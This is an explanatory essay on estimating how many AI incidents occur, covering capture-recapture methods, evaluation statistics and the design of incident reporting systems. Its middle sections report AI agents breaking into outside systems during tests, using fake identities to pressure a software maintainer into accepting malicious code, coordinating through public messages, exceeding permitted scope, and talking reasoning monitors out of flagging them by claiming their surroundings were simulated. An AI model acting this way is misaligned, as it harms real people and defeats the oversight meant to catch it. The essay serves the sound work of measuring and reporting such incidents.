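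The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the same press coverage violate this assumption. Suppose 1,000 harmful events happen and journalists cover 300 of them. Two databases based on that coverage independently include 200 and 150 of the 300 events. They should share about 100, so the formula gives 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300. That is the number of events journalists covered, and the 700 they did not cover have no effect on it. If both databases are also more likely to include prominent stories, they share more entries and the estimate falls below 300.

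The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, the obvious pair of lists for AI, have this problem because both depend on the public to submit media reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found no other databases that tried to collect all publicly known AI harms.

Other faults push the estimate up. If one list covers mainly English-language news and the other mainly Chinese, they share few entries even when each is thorough in its own language. The estimate also rises when an analyst fails to match entries. Overlooking 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists describe them differently raises it from 500 to 750. Dixon and Frase found that the two AI databases use different classifications and collect different details, which makes such mistakes likely.

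A better pair would draw on different sources, such as news reports and complaints to companies. Aviation comes close. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air-traffic staff account for 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that other sources also submitted. With coverage that high, better recording could raise the count by at most about a tenth, so a doubling of reports would have to come mostly from more collisions.

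Changes in coverage are harder to detect when coverage is low. In the opening example, a second, independent list of 80 incidents would share about 4 with the main list in the first year and 8 in the second. The true chance that an incident is recorded has doubled, but a difference between 4 and 8 could easily be due to chance. Analysts would need much longer lists to detect the change, and those are hardest to get where recording is poor.

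### Searching the same records again

A company that keeps records of its tests can search them again to estimate how many incidents it missed. Anthropic did this after its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three intrusions it disclosed in July 2026. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth intrusion, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found the same four intrusions and no others of similar severity.

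Anthropic already knew about those four intrusions, so finding them again was a small test of the scan. A scan that catches only half of such intrusions would still find all four 1 time in 16.

The chance of detecting an incident can also depend on the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the intrusion that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. If later models rationalise more persuasively, fewer of their incidents may be recorded.

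### Tests with a known number of runs

Evaluators who run a test themselves know the exposure exactly and can read every transcript, so the harm rate is the main unknown, at least under the conditions of the test.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 test in which seven models each had to find a protected piece of data on simulated computer networks. In 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The 8.2% therefore measures how often agents behaved in unsanctioned ways, not how often they caused damage.

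If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. The per-model figures in the table follow from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5–14% |

The overall rate depends heavily on which models AISI chose to run. If Mythos 5 had made up two thirds of the runs instead of about one third, the rate would have been about 14%, with no change in any model's behaviour.

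The intervals are also too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs were only as informative as 40 independent ones, the overall interval would be 3% to 21%.

AISI's set-up contributed too. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not told them to use it only for that. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. AISI doesn't think its set-up fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

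### Two models in one simulation

AISI then built a safer test in which nothing could reach the real internet. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used other language models to simulate the computers and people that an agent dealt with. They wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Most scenarios began with a summary of a hard security exercise in which every earlier attempt had failed. The researchers counted a run as a complete attack if the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise.

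GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so 500 runs provide less evidence than 500 independent ones would. Even if they provided only as much as 100 independent runs, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap of 23 percentage points between Astra and Sol.

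It is less certain that the gap measures a difference in willingness to attack. Many runs ended when an agent could not get past a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain a throwaway email address. A more capable model gets further before the run ends, so the count depends on capability as well as willingness. Astra also commented more often than the older models that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. The two models may therefore have differed in how far they treated the same scenarios as real. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour concerning, because Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

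OpenAI reports the opposite ranking in its own test, which also gave models difficult or impossible tasks without the usual safeguards. Sol exceeded the permitted scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results can be correct because each rate depends on the scenarios as well as the model. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face attack, and its newer model may have learned to avoid that kind of failure but not the kind AISI looked for. A regulator who saw only one test would have been too confident about which model behaves better.

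### Why test rates don't carry over to ordinary use

In AISI's test, Astra completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs (52%) on the ten scenarios where it had most often misbehaved in early testing. When Souly and colleagues added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it completed attacks in 4 of 49 runs (8%). Since one line can change the rate this much, a rate measured in testing is weak evidence of the rate among users whose instructions nobody has sampled.

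Ordinary use differs in larger ways as well. Few people ask a model to break into a computer, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. A rate for ordinary use would need at least two more factors:

incidents per session = share of sessions like the test × rate in the test × share that safeguards fail to stop

The 29.2% rate in AISI's test is not enough to predict the number of attacks in real use, which also depends on how many sessions resemble the test scenarios and how many attacks safeguards stop. Suppose there are 2 billion sessions and safeguards stop 99% of attacks. If one session in a million resembles the scenarios, about six attacks would get past the safeguards. If one in 10,000 does, about 600 would.

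Anthropic is similarly cautious about its own reconstruction of the Mythos 5 intrusion. In the reconstruction, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Fixed tests are better for comparing models under the same conditions, or one model before and after a change in its safeguards.

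Even that comparison fails if the test changes. After July, AISI began tightening control of internet access during tests, and in October it published an update on the security of its evaluations. A repeat of the July exercise could therefore produce fewer unsanctioned actions just because agents could reach less of the internet. Running the same model under both set-ups would separate the effect of the tighter controls from that of a change in model, but using the old set-up would expose real people to risk. A simulation avoids that risk, though the result would depend partly on the model's beliefs about the simulation.

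### Changes of rule and severe events

When an incident database changes its counting rules, editors can measure how much of a jump comes from the change by applying the old and new rules side by side for a period. Suppose that in one year the old rules give 200 incidents and the new rules give 260, a ratio of 1.3. The next year, editors use only the new rules and count 299. Dividing 299 by 1.3 gives 230 incidents on the old basis, a rise of 15%. Comparing 299 directly with 200 would suggest a rise of almost 50%.

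The factor of 1.3 holds only while the mix of incidents stays roughly the same. If the new rule adds mostly deepfakes and deepfakes then become more common, 1.3 is too low. Editors should therefore calculate a separate factor for each main category, although a short overlap may provide too few cases in the smaller ones. Counting under both rules also takes time, which volunteer editors already lack. They can apply the new rule to old records instead, but only if the new rule is narrower than the old one, since nobody can reclassify events that were never recorded.

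Another safeguard is to count only events that are hard to miss, such as deaths. If databases already record nearly all of them, better reporting can't raise the count much. But severe events are rare. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Small counts also vary a lot by chance. If a database records three deaths one year and six the next, the risk may not have changed. If two years were equally dangerous, nine deaths would split at least that unevenly between them about half the time.

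Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, are far more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim quote an estimate that they can be 300 times as common. Near misses are useful for learning what goes wrong, but poor for measuring trends, because whether anyone reports one depends so much on the reporter. Severe AI incidents can also go unrecorded, because although a death is hard to overlook, a chatbot's part in it may stay hidden until someone reads the conversation.

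### Designing reports that analysts can use

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They set out seven choices that the designer of an AI incident reporting system has to make: the system's purpose, who reports to whom, which types of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. They do not propose a single system for AI.

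Wei and Heim mainly advise regulators to separate reporting channels by purpose, with compulsory reports for severe events and voluntary ones for near misses. Punishing companies for serious harm requires compulsory reports and clear thresholds. Learning from small failures depends on people volunteering information, which they are less likely to do if a fine may follow. Wei and Heim also suggest that companies file a brief report soon after a severe incident and add details later.

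Dixon and Frase recommend a similar hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and public reports, with common definitions and an independent body to investigate major incidents. A hybrid system would also give analysts the separately sourced lists they need for capture–recapture, if the authorities keep the channels distinct and record enough detail to match reports. When reports are fully anonymous, it can be hard to tell that two of them describe the same event.

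If a law makes companies report usage along with incidents, companies with no incidents have to report their usage too, or the calculated incident rate will be too high. Suppose ten companies each have 100 million sessions, and four of them report a total of 20 incidents. Dividing by those four companies' sessions gives 0.05 incidents per million sessions, while the true rate for all ten is 0.02.

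### Secrecy, liability and cost

Companies may object that usage is a commercial secret. Wei and Heim note that AI developers have been reluctant to share even basic technical information, and that competition may discourage voluntary reporting. A regulator could keep usage figures confidential and publish only rates, but anyone could then calculate a company's usage from its rate and a public list of incidents. For example, a company with 40 listed incidents and a rate of 0.02 per million sessions must have had 2,000 million sessions. Publishing one rate for the whole industry hides more, unless there are only two large companies and each can subtract its own figures to find the other's. Publishing usage in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 3,000 million sessions, would protect companies better but could hide a doubling of use.

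Fear of lawsuits is another obstacle because it can lead companies to keep fewer records. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. This protection may increase reporting, but it also withholds evidence from people who were harmed.

Voluntary systems can also fail because too few companies join. American aviation's confidential reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when the railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Compulsory systems can create unnecessary work. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

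A reporting law may also reduce the harm it is meant to track. Wei and Heim cite a study in which requiring companies to report data breaches to state authorities cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies became more careful. Under such a law, official breach reports would probably rise even as identity theft fell. The researcher could see the improvement only because consumers' complaints were counted separately and didn't depend on what companies chose to report.
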